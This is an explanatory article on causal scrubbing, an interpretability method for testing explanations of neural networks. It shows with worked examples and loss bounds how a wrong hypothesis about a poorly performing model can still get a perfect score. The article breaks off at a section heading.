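# Causal scrubbing on models that perform poorly: when a passing score can be trusted

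## What does causal scrubbing test, and how?

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network works internally. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, introduced it in the post *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022. A researcher states an explanation formally, and a program then swaps the network's internal values for others in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right. The explanation passes if the network performs as well on average after the swaps as before. A few months later, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) showed in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that a wrong explanation can also pass, with a perfect score, and that this is more likely when the network already performs poorly on the test data. Whether a pass on such a network can be trusted depends on exactly which values the program swaps and which averages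 it compares.

### The problem

A neural network turns an input into an output through many stages of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called its activations. We can draw this process as a computational graph, with a node for each computation and an arrow wherever one computation uses the result of another. A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct answer, so a model with a low average loss is good at its task.

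Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find a readable algorithm in such a graph. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) requires the algorithm to be a faithful simplification of the model's opaque low-level details. Faithfulness is the hard part to establish. Suppose a researcher studies a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses balances, and concludes that one component compares the number of opening and closing parentheses. Her account may be wrong even if it fits everything she has looked at.

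Redwood Research complained that the field had no standard way to settle such questions. One team had located facts inside the language model GPT-2 and supported the claim by overwriting some neurons and showing that the model's output then matched a different fact. Another team, writing about "induction heads" (components that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen), offered six lines of evidence. To evaluate either result, readers had to understand the model and the explanation in depth and then use their own judgment. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program derives the checks from a stated property.

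Ablation was the nearest thing to a common tool. It overwrites some part of the network and measures the loss again, which should rise if the part is important and stay the same if it isn't. This works for claims about which parts matter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, that ablation is less suited to claims about what information a part carries. Causal scrubbing extends ablation to cover these claims, such as the parentheses claim above about what the component counts.

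### The parts of a hypothesis

The method starts with a dataset D and a function f, and the thing to explain is the average of f over D. In the usual case each item of D contains an input x together with its correct label y, and f contains the model together with the loss:

f(x, y) = loss(model(x), y)

The researcher is then explaining why the model gets its average loss on D. The method treats the model and the measure applied to it as one function, f, which need not be a loss. For instance, a researcher could explain the correlation between a neuron's activation in a vision model and the orientation of a curve in the picture. The quantity to be explained is always an average, so an explanation can succeed in Redwood's sense without reproducing the model's output on each input.

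A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of f. It must give the same value as f on every possible input.
- I is the interpretation, a second and usually much simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as "is the first number greater than 3?".
- c is a map from the nodes of I to the nodes of G. It pairs each named quantity with the part of the network that supposedly represents it. Two nodes of I may not share a partner, every arrow in I must have a counterpart in G, and c must pair input with input and output with output.

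Any node of G without a partner in I is, under the hypothesis, unimportant for the behaviour. The same goes for arrows.

The map c only pairs nodes. It has no rule for translating "true" into a particular activation, so a researcher who thinks a component represents a yes-or-no question need not know which numbers stand for yes. As a result, the method tests only whether inputs that agree on the named quantity are interchangeable at the paired component, which is a weaker claim than she probably has in mind. Redwood thought this was enough for a meaningful test, but conceded that it cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

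Researchers can draw G in many ways, because only its final output has to match that of f. They routinely split a sum into its terms, merge several components into one node, or divide an activation into a part that supposedly carries the feature and a remainder that supposedly does not. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix*, the appendix to Redwood's post, notes that some permitted rewrites are useless, such as replacing the entire model with a lookup table of its outputs. Chan and colleagues count the freedom to rewrite among the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

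### An example with three numbers

Redwood's example uses inputs of the form (z1, z2, z3, y), where z1, z2 and z3 are numbers and y is a label. In the model's graph, nodes A, B and C all take the numbers as input, and D (here a node, not the dataset) combines their outputs. The loss compares D's output with y. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether z1 > 3, B computes whether z2 > 3, D takes the OR of the two, and z3 and C are unimportant.

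The inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both have a first number above 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second input should work just as well in a run on the first. The same swap should work for node D, since the OR is true on both inputs, but not for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. This first kind of swap replaces a node's activation with its activation on another input that is equivalent for that node under the hypothesis.

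The other kind concerns whatever the hypothesis leaves out. Under the hypothesis, A needs only z1, so the z2 and z3 that feed into A can come from any item in the dataset. Likewise, B can receive a random z1 and z3, and C can run on a random item. These replacements are independent of one another. To show this, Redwood unfolds the graph into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, so A, B and C can all receive different data in a single run.

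Causal scrubbing performs both kinds of swap together, as many as the hypothesis permits. In the following example run with invented numbers, the reference input, whose label is used to score the result, is (5, 6, 7, True).

| Node | Items drawn | What the node runs on | Result if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (8, 0, 4), which agrees with the reference on the OR | the results of A, B and C below | true |
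| A | (4, 9, 2), which agrees with (8, 0, 4) on z1 > 3; a random item for the rest | (4, 1, 0) | true |
| B | (7, 2, 5), which agrees with (8, 0, 4) on z2 > 3; a random item for the rest | (0, 2, 3) | false |
| C | a random item | (2, 2, 8) | irrelevant |

All three original numbers have been replaced. B has changed from true to false, which is allowed because the OR is still true. If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers "true" and its loss against the label True is as low as before. But suppose A actually computes whether z1 + z3 is greater than 6. On the reference input that sum is 12, so A gives true. In the scrubbed run it is 4, so A and D both give false and the loss goes up. Randomizing z3 has therefore revealed that A depends on it, which was not part of the hypothesis.

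An accurate interpretation should reproduce the model's errors as well as its successes, so it does not have to be a good solution to the task. If the dataset contains (9, 1, 2, False), for example, the OR is true but the label is False, so the hypothesis predicts that the model gets this item wrong.

### The algorithm

The program begins at the output and works backwards. Whenever it needs an activation, it looks for all the inputs in the dataset that could supply that activation under the hypothesis, picks one at random, and then treats the activations further upstream in the same way. In plain pseudocode, where the parents of a node are the nodes that feed into it:

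```
scrubbed_average(G, I, c, D):
    repeat many times:
        draw a reference input x at random from D
        record scrub(output node of I, x)
    return the average of the recorded values

scrub(node n of I, input x):
    m = the partner of n in G
    if m is the input node:
        return x
    r = an input drawn at random from D
    for each parent p of m:
        if p is the partner of some parent q of n:
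            s = a random input from D on which q has the same value as on x
            value[p] = scrub(q, s)
        else:
            value[p] = the activation of p when G runs on r
    return the result of m on these values
```

In the inner loop, agreement is always with the input passed down from the previous step, no longer with the original reference input. B could flip in the table because the program matched it to (8, 0, 4), the item it had drawn for D, and no longer used the 6 in the reference input.

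All the unimportant parents of a node take their activations from the same random input r. Redwood chose this because otherwise the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. A researcher can draw an attention layer as one node or as a dozen, and using a separate random input for each of the dozen would test the same idea more harshly. In the appendix, Redwood describes other sampling choices as reasonable too, and as subtly different hypotheses.

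The recorded average is called the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed(h, D), where h is the hypothesis, or the scrubbed loss when f is a loss. The researcher compares it with the model's ordinary average of f over D. If the hypothesis is accurate, the two should be about equal.

A simpler design would try one swap at a time. In the discussion under Redwood Research's post, one of the authors concluded that the recursion was necessary because its purpose is to give a single number for the whole explanation, and saw no way to get that number without applying every intervention at once. The recursion visits each node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

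Redwood used causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks parentheses. Testing the most detailed hypothesis meant mixing up to 51 different inputs in one run. This hypothesis combined one claim about which three attention heads pass important information to the output with two claims about how those heads arrive at it. Redwood measured recovered performance on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. The scrubbed model recovered 88% or 84% with the first claim and either one of the other two, and 72% with all three. A more detailed hypothesis requires more swaps, often several layers deep, which gives the test more chances to find a mistake. Redwood took the 72% as a sign that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways.

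### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Before 2022, researchers who ablated a component mostly set its activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which replaces the activation with the value the component has on another input drawn from the dataset. Redwood argues that when researchers call a component unimportant, they mean that the way its values vary between inputs doesn't help with the task. The network may still depend on those values being of the usual sort, since replacing them with enormous numbers would in practice destroy the model's behaviour. A value from a random input tests this claim closely because it is of the usual sort but unrelated to the right answer for the current input.

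The component may never take the value zero or its mean value. If its activations lie on a ring, for example, their mean falls in the empty middle, and training has not constrained what the network does there. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes a model that predicts a number and happens to predict larger ones whenever a certain module is at its mean. Suppose the module is irrelevant on the data being tested. Mean ablation still increases the loss where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look important, and reduces the loss where the model guesses too low. The result therefore depends on which way the model was already wrong, which is a problem when testing models that are often wrong.

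Fixed values also remove variation that the network may rely on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, a third module, M3, takes over and does almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 resembles dropout, so M3 takes over, the loss barely changes, and M2 appears to have been doing nothing. With resampling, M2 supplies a normal-looking value from the wrong input, and performance drops. The appendix calls the example somewhat unrealistic, but the example shows that ablation with a constant can hide a real contribution.

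### What scrubbing preserves

The appendix proves that scrubbing preserves much of the run's structure despite the many random replacements. Each node in the unfolded interpretation takes its value from an item of the dataset D assigned to it. Lemma 1 relies on the fact that, over many runs, this item has exactly the distribution of D, so no input turns up more often at a node during scrubbing than it does in the dataset.

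The proof works from the output towards the inputs. The reference input is a random draw from D, so the statement holds at the output. Suppose it holds at some node, and consider the next node upstream. For example, suppose the dataset has 1,000 equally likely items, of which 600 have z1 > 3. The item passed on is one of those 600 with probability 0.6, and the program then picks one of the 600 at random, so each has probability 0.6 × 1/600 = 1/1,000. Each of the other 400 has probability 0.4 × 1/400 = 1/1,000. Swapping items within a group does not change how often the group comes up, and every member of the group is equally likely to be picked.

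Every node of the interpretation therefore receives its usual mixture of values, including the usual combinations. If z1 > 3 and z2 > 3 tend to be true together in the data, the OR node still receives them as true together just as often, because the program matches A and B to the same item. Scrubbing removes any further link between the branches. Given that A is "true", the exact size of its z1 is unrelated to the z2 that reaches B.

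Causal scrubbing randomises everything that the hypothesis does not fix. Theorem 2 makes this precise using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. Of all the ways to assign inputs to the copies in the unfolded graph while preserving the joint distribution of inputs to every interpretation node, causal scrubbing has the highest entropy. If the set of inputs is finite, it is the only one with that entropy.

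The appendix also shows that the amount of this randomness equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each node of the interpretation discards. A node that reduces the number 8 to "greater than 3" discards the specific value, and scrubbing randomises exactly what was discarded. An interpretation that keeps the complete input at every node and includes every part of the model discards nothing. It permits no real swaps, so it passes the test whatever the model does.

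The guarantee covers the values in the interpretation but not the activations in the network. An unimportant node takes its activation from a run on a real input, but the node after it may receive a combination of activations that no single input would produce. In the table, A ran on the triple (4, 1, 0), which need not occur in the dataset. This is harmless if A depends on z1 alone. Otherwise, the model is computing on an artificial mixture, and Lemma 1 does not determine whether its performance will get worse or better.

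### What a pass is evidence for

If a hypothesis is true, the swaps it permits leave the average unchanged. So a clear change in the average is evidence against the hypothesis. An unchanged average is much weaker evidence for it, because the swaps permitted by a false hypothesis can also leave the average unchanged.

Some false hypotheses pass because no input in the dataset distinguishes them from true ones. If z1 > 3 and z2 > 3 agree on every item in the dataset, grouping the items by either condition gives the same groups, so a researcher who mistakes one for the other will test the same swaps. The dataset may also have too few inputs that share a property. Redwood gives the example of a text with a certain first name at three given positions and a certain surname at three others. Probably only one sequence on the web has that property, so it can only be swapped with itself, and a claim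 about such sequences goes untested. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the method requires two inputs to have exactly the same value, and they seldom do.

In the appendix, Redwood concludes that causal scrubbing does not work like a proof checker, which is software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Redwood guesses that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and regards interpretability arguments as defeasible, meaning that a good argument may still be overturned by a better one later.

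Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. In a comment, he instead described it as a way to work out one particularly aggressive prediction of a hypothesis, that the average will stay the same when all the permitted swaps are made at once, and then check that prediction against the facts. On this view, a false hypothesis can pass because false theories often make true predictions, but a failure is hard to excuse. An early commenter had worried that the method was too strict about what counts as a genuine circuit. Shlegeris answered that a researcher who claims a certain structure has thereby claimed that the swaps are harmless, and he did not see how the claim could be true if the swaps do damage. He left open how bad a middling score is.

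How much we can trust a pass then depends on how easily a wrong hypothesis could get one. Scrubbing destroys every correlation inside the model that the hypothesis doesn't mention. This can hurt performance, but the appendix reports several cases in which it helps. Improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others in the average, so a missing piece of the explanation doesn't always show up as a higher loss.

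## How can a wrong explanation of a weak model get a perfect score?

Scheurer and colleagues tested whether causal scrubbing gives better scores to better explanations. Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained network, so they built small computational graphs by hand and knew exactly what each one computed. For each graph they wrote down the correct hypothesis, changed it to make it worse, and compared the scores. In two of their examples the worse hypothesis scored no worse than the correct one, because improvements on some inputs cancelled the damage on others. They call this cancellation. In both examples the graph was already making mistakes before scrubbing.

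Researchers still rely on causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists it as one of two popular ways to check whether a proposed circuit causes a behaviour.

### A graph that makes no mistakes

The study began with a control, a graph that adds four digits between 0 and 9 from left to right, as ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The label is the correct sum, so the graph's loss is 0. The study used causal scrubbing with 10,000 resamples to test 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a graph could add the digits. The score was the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between output and label.

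The true hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0. Random labels gave 68.2, close to the calculated value of 66 for two unrelated sums of four digits. The other hypotheses did worse the more steps they had wrong. Swapping x0 and x1 made no difference, as expected, because the graph adds these two first and their order doesn't affect the sum.

A hypothesis with the digits in the wrong order can make the graph's output wrong. For example, the digits of the input [4, 9, 6, 1] sum to 20, and after two additions the graph holds 4 + 9 + 6 = 19. Suppose we hypothesize that it has instead added the first, second and fourth digits, which sum to 14. The program may then take the running total from any input on which those three digits sum to 14, such as [5, 5, 0, 4]. The graph's running total on that input is 5 + 5 + 0 = 10, and adding one more digit can bring it to at most 19, so it cannot reach 20.

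The graph made no errors before scrubbing, so every change to its output introduces an error, and no improvement on other inputs can offset it.

### A model that returns one bit

In the first of the two failures, the dataset has four equally common inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The label is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit. It is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, so its mean absolute error (the average distance between output and label) is 0.5. The incorrect hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit.

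Under this hypothesis, inputs with the same second bit are interchangeable. If the reference input is 01, the program runs the model on either 01 or 11, and the model returns 0 or 1. In this dataset the second bit carries no information about the first, so the scrubbed output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the reference input.

| Reference input | Label | Original output | Original error | Inputs the program may use | Average error after scrubbing |
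|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the model right half the time on every input. Before scrubbing, it was always right on 00 and 10 and always wrong on 01 and 11, so the damage and the improvement cancel and the average stays at 0.5. The authors measured 0.51 and attributed the difference to sampling noise. This is plausible, since an average of 10,000 coin flips typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.005 and they rounded to two decimals. A coin flip differs from the original output half the time, so scrubbing changed the model's answer in about half of the runs without any real change in the loss.

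However, the model in this example does no better than random labels, which also give a loss of 0.50, and the false hypothesis passes because of this. The model is wrong exactly when the second bit is 1. Suppose we keep the first bit evenly split but let the second bit be 1 in only 30% of the inputs. The model's loss is then 0.3, but the scrubbed output is still a coin flip with a loss of 0.5, the same as random labels, so the hypothesis fails completely. The XOR example therefore proves that a false hypothesis can pass, but only for a model that does no better than chance, which is the reason for the second example.

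### A model whose answer is always 2 too high

Each input in the second example is a list of numbers such as [4, 9, 6, 1]. The last number is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The label is the sum of the list, which is 20 here. The model adds up the list correctly and then adds 2, so it returns 22. Its absolute error is 2 on every input, compared with 6.0 for random labels. According to the incorrect hypothesis, the model ignores the last number and adds up the others.

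The program can therefore replace the last number with one from another input. This gives four equally likely cases for any choice of the other digits:

| Reference input | Label | Last number after the swap | Scrubbed output | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 6, 1] | 20 | +1 | 22 | 2 |
| [4, 9, 6, 1] | 20 | −1 | 20 | 0 |
| [4, 9, 6, −1] | 18 | −1 | 20 | 2 |
| [4, 9, 6, −1] | 18 | +1 | 22 | 4 |

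When the program replaces a +1 with a −1, the output falls by 2 and the model's mistake disappears, so the loss is 0. When it replaces a −1 with a +1, the mistake doubles and the loss is 4. In the remaining half of cases, the loss stays at 2. The average is 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 2, which is the original loss. Scheurer and colleagues measured 2.0, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss. They note that the losses on individual inputs would have exposed the problem.

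The test failed to detect a fairly small omission. The three digits account for about 96% of the variance of the model's output and the last number for the other 4%, so the hypothesis is mostly right. But it is still false, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly predict that the model's answer stays the same when the last number changes.

### How the signal fades

The study tried only an offset of 2. If we repeat the calculation with other offsets, we can watch the model's error hide the omission. Let the model add b instead of 2, with b somewhere between 0 and 2. The original error is then b on every input. In half the runs, scrubbing leaves the output alone and the error is still b. In a quarter of the runs the output is 2 higher and the error is b + 2. In the remaining quarter the output is 2 lower. An answer that was b too high is now 2 − b too low, so the absolute error is 2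 − b. Together:

scrubbed loss = b/2 + (b + 2)/4 + (2 − b)/4 = 1 + b/2

Subtracting the original loss b gives the rise that a researcher would see:

rise = 1 − b/2

| Offset b | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Rise | Average change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

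In every row, the model uses the last number in the same way, and scrubbing changes its output by the same average amount. The hypothesis is therefore equally wrong in each row, but the evidence against it shrinks steadily as the model gets worse.

Above an offset of 2, the rise remains 0. The scrubbed output is then too high in every run, so an upward shift of 2 adds exactly as much error as a downward shift of 2 removes. In this example, false acceptance therefore happens whenever the original error is at least as large as the change that scrubbing makes, and the offset doesn't have to match the missing number. The omission would be hidden just as well if the model were 2 too high on some lists of digits and 2 too low on others.

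Larger errors can also hide larger omissions. If the last number were −5 or +5, a swap could change the output by 10, and an offset of 10 would hide that change completely.

In the rows where the loss rises only slightly, a large gap in the explanation may also look like a minor imperfection. With enough resamples, 1.75 is easy to distinguish from 1.5, but researchers seldom insist on an exact match. Redwood Research acknowledges that in practice it accepts hypotheses that don't perfectly preserve performance, and calls this an inconsistency in its approach.

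### How much can change without anyone noticing?

The offset example is artificial, but the role of the model's error in it is general. For any model and any hypothesis, the two losses limit how much scrubbing can have changed the outputs. Take a single run, and let m be the original output on the reference input, s the scrubbed output and y the label. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from m to s cannot be greater than the distance from m to y and on to s:

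|m − s| ≤ |m − y| + |s − y|

Averaging over all runs gives

output disagreement ≤ original loss + scrubbed loss

where the output disagreement is the average distance between the scrubbed and the original output on the same reference input. In the offset example the limit is 2 + 2 = 4 and the actual disagreement is 1.

This holds for absolute loss and for 0-1 loss, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. If the original and scrubbed answers differ, at least one is wrong, so every changed answer adds at least one error to the total.

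If a classifier is 95% accurate before and after scrubbing, both losses are 0.05, so scrubbing changed at most 10% of its answers. If it is 60% accurate before and after, both losses are 0.4, and scrubbing may have changed up to 80% of them. If the model makes no errors, a perfect score means that scrubbing changed no answers. The hypothesis may still be wrong about the internal steps, but the swaps it permits don't affect the output.

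| Accuracy before and after scrubbing | Largest share of answers that can have changed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 80% |

Scheurer and colleagues describe the same idea without a formula, writing that a model's poor performance gives a hypothesis "more wiggle room" to do better on some inputs and worse on others.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) proved a very similar inequality in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, but they used it to study how often two classifiers of nearly equal accuracy could disagree about individual people, for example about who will reoffend after release. If the best available classifier has an error rate R, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most a fraction 2R + ε of cases. Marx and colleagues also observe that a less accurate baseline leaves more "room" for conflicting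 predictions. In causal scrubbing, R corresponds to the model's original error rate and ε to the rise after scrubbing.

Marx and colleagues also give an example that reaches the limit, using XOR data. The dataset has 100 points, 25 for each combination of two bits. A linear classifier, which has to separate the two classes with a straight line, can get at most 75 of them right. They list four classifiers that do this, each wrong on a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, twice the 25 errors each one makes.

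They also found that in COMPAS, a real dataset of criminal defendants, a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it on over 17% of the people. But they used an optimisation program to search for the competitor that disagreed most. Causal scrubbing makes random swaps permitted by a hypothesis that a researcher wrote in good faith, so it may produce much less disagreement than is possible.

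For simple hypotheses, the way the program draws its inputs further limits how often the original and scrubbed answers can differ. Suppose the interpretation has one node between input and output, as in "the model returns the second bit", and the model answers yes or no. The program replaces the whole input with a random one from the same group of interchangeable inputs. The original and scrubbed answers are then two independent draws from the answers the model gives in that group. If a share p of these is "yes", the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The XOR example reaches this maximum.

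Accuracy further limits how many answers scrubbing can change. Within a group, the scrubbed answer has no connection to the label of the reference input, so its accuracy there cannot be higher than the share of the more common answer. For the scrubbed model to stay 60% accurate, the more common answer must therefore average at least 60% across the groups. At most 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the answers can then change, well below 80%. For a model that is 95% accurate, the same calculation gives 9.5%, almost the same as the general limit. The difference between accurate and inaccurate models is therefore smaller after this correction, but it remains. Hypotheses with more nodes can exceed these figures, because the model then runs on mixtures of inputs and may give answers that it never gave in the group.

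These limits make a false acceptance possible but don't determine how often one will occur. Perhaps every wrong hypothesis that researchers would actually propose about a 60% accurate model would raise the loss noticeably. Scheurer and colleagues state that cancellation becomes more likely as the loss goes up, but they support this with the wiggle-room argument and their two examples, not a count of failures across many graphs. Their results apply to neural networks in the sense that causal scrubbing treats all computational graphs alike. They explicitly make no claim about how likely such situations are in trained networks.

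### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its usual loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and about 0.69 nats if it is 0.5.

To measure how far scrubbing has changed such an output, we can use the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Let p be the original probabilities, q the scrubbed ones and y the correct token. The distance between p and complete certainty about y is 1 − p(y), and 1 − p(y) is never greater than −ln p(y). The triangle inequality then gives:

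distance between p and q ≤ (1 − p(y)) + (1 − q(y)) ≤ −ln p(y) − ln q(y)

The right-hand side is the sum of the original and scrubbed log losses, so the average distance is again at most that sum. If both losses are 0.05 nats, scrubbing has moved the probabilities by at most 0.10 on average, which is a useful guarantee.

Once each loss reaches 0.5 nats, however, the sum is 1, and every possible output satisfies the limit. Such losses are hard to avoid on ordinary text because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. If three tokens are equally likely at some point, even a model that predicts these probabilities exactly has an average loss of ln 3 there, or about 1.1 nats. The two losses then add up to about 2.2, so the limit again rules out no outputs. When the loss is high, an unchanged average therefore doesn't guarantee on its own that the outputs are similar, whether the model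 is a bad classifier or an excellent language model.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compares two classifiers with nearly equal log losses, 0.41 and 0.42. They make the same yes-or-no predictions, but for one example the first gives a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%, a distance of about 0.31. The limit on the average distance is 0.83, so two classifiers with these losses could disagree far more.

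If a researcher chooses prompts that have only one sensible continuation, a good model's log loss may be close to 0. The limit is then informative again, but only about those prompts.

### What squared loss can detect

For squared loss we can calculate exactly what causal scrubbing picks up, as long as the hypothesis has one node. Under such a hypothesis only a certain feature of the input matters, for example the sum of the first three numbers. The program replaces the reference input x with a random input x′ that has the same feature, and compares the model's output m(x′) with the label y that belongs to x. With E for the average over the dataset and the random draws, multiplying out the squares gives:

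original loss = E[m(x)²] − 2E[m(x)y] + E[y²]

scrubbed loss = E[m(x′)²] − 2E[m(x′)y] + E[y²]

The last terms are identical. The first terms are equal too, because x′ has the same distribution as x, as Redwood Research showed in proving Lemma 1. Only the middle terms can differ:

rise = 2 × (E[m(x)y] − E[m(x′)y])

The difference in brackets is the covariance between the model's output and the label within each group of interchangeable inputs, averaged over the groups. Covariance measures whether two quantities go up and down together. Scrubbing removes this covariance within groups but preserves the relationship between output and label across groups, so the squared loss rises by twice the covariance removed.

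We can check this against the model that adds an offset b. Lists whose first three numbers have the same sum form a group. Within a group, the output and the label both rise by 2 when the last number changes from −1 to +1, so their covariance is 1. The squared loss should therefore rise by 2, and it does, from b² to b² + 2 for any offset. At the study's offset of 2, it would have risen from 4 to 6, showing that something was wrong with the hypothesis.

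So that false acceptance depended on using absolute error. The study's control used squared error, so it differs from the offset example in loss function as well as model accuracy. The XOR example doesn't have this complication, because squaring doesn't change errors of 0 and 1. In the comments under the study, Scheurer and colleagues attribute cancellation mostly to averaging and less to the particular metric. Cancellation does require averaging, but in the offset example a different metric would have been enough to reject the hypothesis.

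Squared loss fails in a different situation, when the model's output varies within a group for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose the label is a number z1, and the model returns z1 + 10 × z2, where z2 is −1 or +1 at random. Its answer is always 10 too high or 10 too low, so its squared loss is 100. The hypothesis is that the model returns z1 and ignores z2. Scrubbing replaces z2 with a random sign, which changes the output by 20 in half of the runs. The loss on every input is still 100, so in this case even comparing the losses on individual inputs would not reveal the error.

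An accurate model could not behave like this, because swings of 20 that are unrelated to the label are errors and would raise its loss. The problem concerns weak models because the more of a model's output is unrelated to the label, the more of it a hypothesis can leave out without affecting the score.

An extreme case is the hypothesis that the model computes the correct label. All inputs in a group then have the same label, so within a group there is no covariance between label and output for scrubbing to remove. Scrubbing only redistributes the losses among inputs with the same label, which leaves the average unchanged for every model and every loss function. The hypothesis is nearly true of the outputs of a model that is almost always right, but it gets the same perfect score on a model that is right 60% of the time, even though it is then false for 40% of the inputs. The perfect score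 is therefore no evidence for this one-node hypothesis. A researcher would normally go on to specify how the model computes the label, and the added nodes permit further swaps that may raise the loss.

The model that returns the first of two bits shows that the loss may have little to do with the amount of change. The following table gives the results for five one-node hypotheses about this model on the original dataset, which has four equally common inputs.

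| What the model supposedly returns | Groups of interchangeable inputs | Answers changed by scrubbing | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit (true) | {00, 01} and {10, 11} | 0% | 0.50 |
| The second bit | {00, 10} and {01, 11} | 50% | 0.50 |
| The XOR, which is the correct label | {00, 11} and {01, 10} | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 only if both bits are 1 | {00, 01, 10} and {11} | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0 only if both bits are 0 | {00} and {01, 10, 11} | 33% | 0.33 |

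The second-bit and XOR hypotheses change the most answers but leave the loss unchanged. The last two change fewer answers, but one raises the loss and the other lowers it. The first bit has no covariance with the XOR over the whole dataset, but it does within the larger groups that these two hypotheses create. The model is right on two of the three inputs 00, 01 and 10, so mixing up its answers there raises the loss. It is wrong on two of the three inputs 01, 10 and 11, and mixing up those answers removes more mistakes than it adds. The loss then falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so the false hypothesis makes the model look better than it is.

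## Can scrubbing remove a model's mistakes and so hide a gap in the explanation?

Scrubbing can make a model better at its task, as it did for the last hypothesis in the table above. The improvement can cancel the damage from something the hypothesis leaves out. Redwood Research described three such improvements when it published the method.

### Answers that the model doesn't know

In the first case, the model plays a guessing game. Each input consists of a natural number and a mode, EASY or HARD, and the two modes are equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that this bit looks random to anyone who cannot compute the function. The model can output 0, 1 or "I don't know", and it earns points as follows:

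| Mode | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Higher scores are better here, unlike with a loss. Suppose the model cannot compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. A guess earns 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 points on average in EASY mode and 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and output "I don't know" in HARD mode, which earns (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 on average.

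According to the false hypothesis, the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. The hypothesis has one node, so the program replaces the whole input with another that has the same supposed output. If a HARD number's correct bit is 1, the program may replace it with another HARD number whose correct bit is 1, or with an EASY number on which the model guesses 1. These two kinds of replacement are equally likely if the model guesses 0 and 1 equally often. The model outputs "I don't know" on the HARD replacement and scores 0, but on the EASY replacement it outputs 1, which is correct for the original number and scores 10. The same swaps lower the score on EASY inputs, because half the time the model now outputs "I don't know" instead of guessing.

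| Mode | Original score | Scrubbed score |
|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HARD | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The model is no better at computing hashes than before. The correct answers come from the interpretation, which the program uses to decide which inputs are interchangeable. For a HARD number, the program uses the interpretation to compute the right bit, then often picks an EASY input on which the model outputs that bit.

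Causal scrubbing measures the distance between the two averages, and 2.625 is far from 0.25, so a two-sided comparison would flag this hypothesis. Redwood Research presents it as a very false hypothesis getting a great score, which is true if the researcher checks only whether the scrubbed model does at least as well as the original.

The flag disappears if we lower the reward for a correct HARD answer from 10 to 0.5. The model still gains nothing by guessing in HARD mode, so its original score remains 0.25. After scrubbing, it earns 0.25 on EASY inputs and 0.25 (half of 0.5) on HARD inputs. The original and scrubbed averages are now identical, although scrubbing has changed half of the model's outputs.

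### Components that restrain a heuristic

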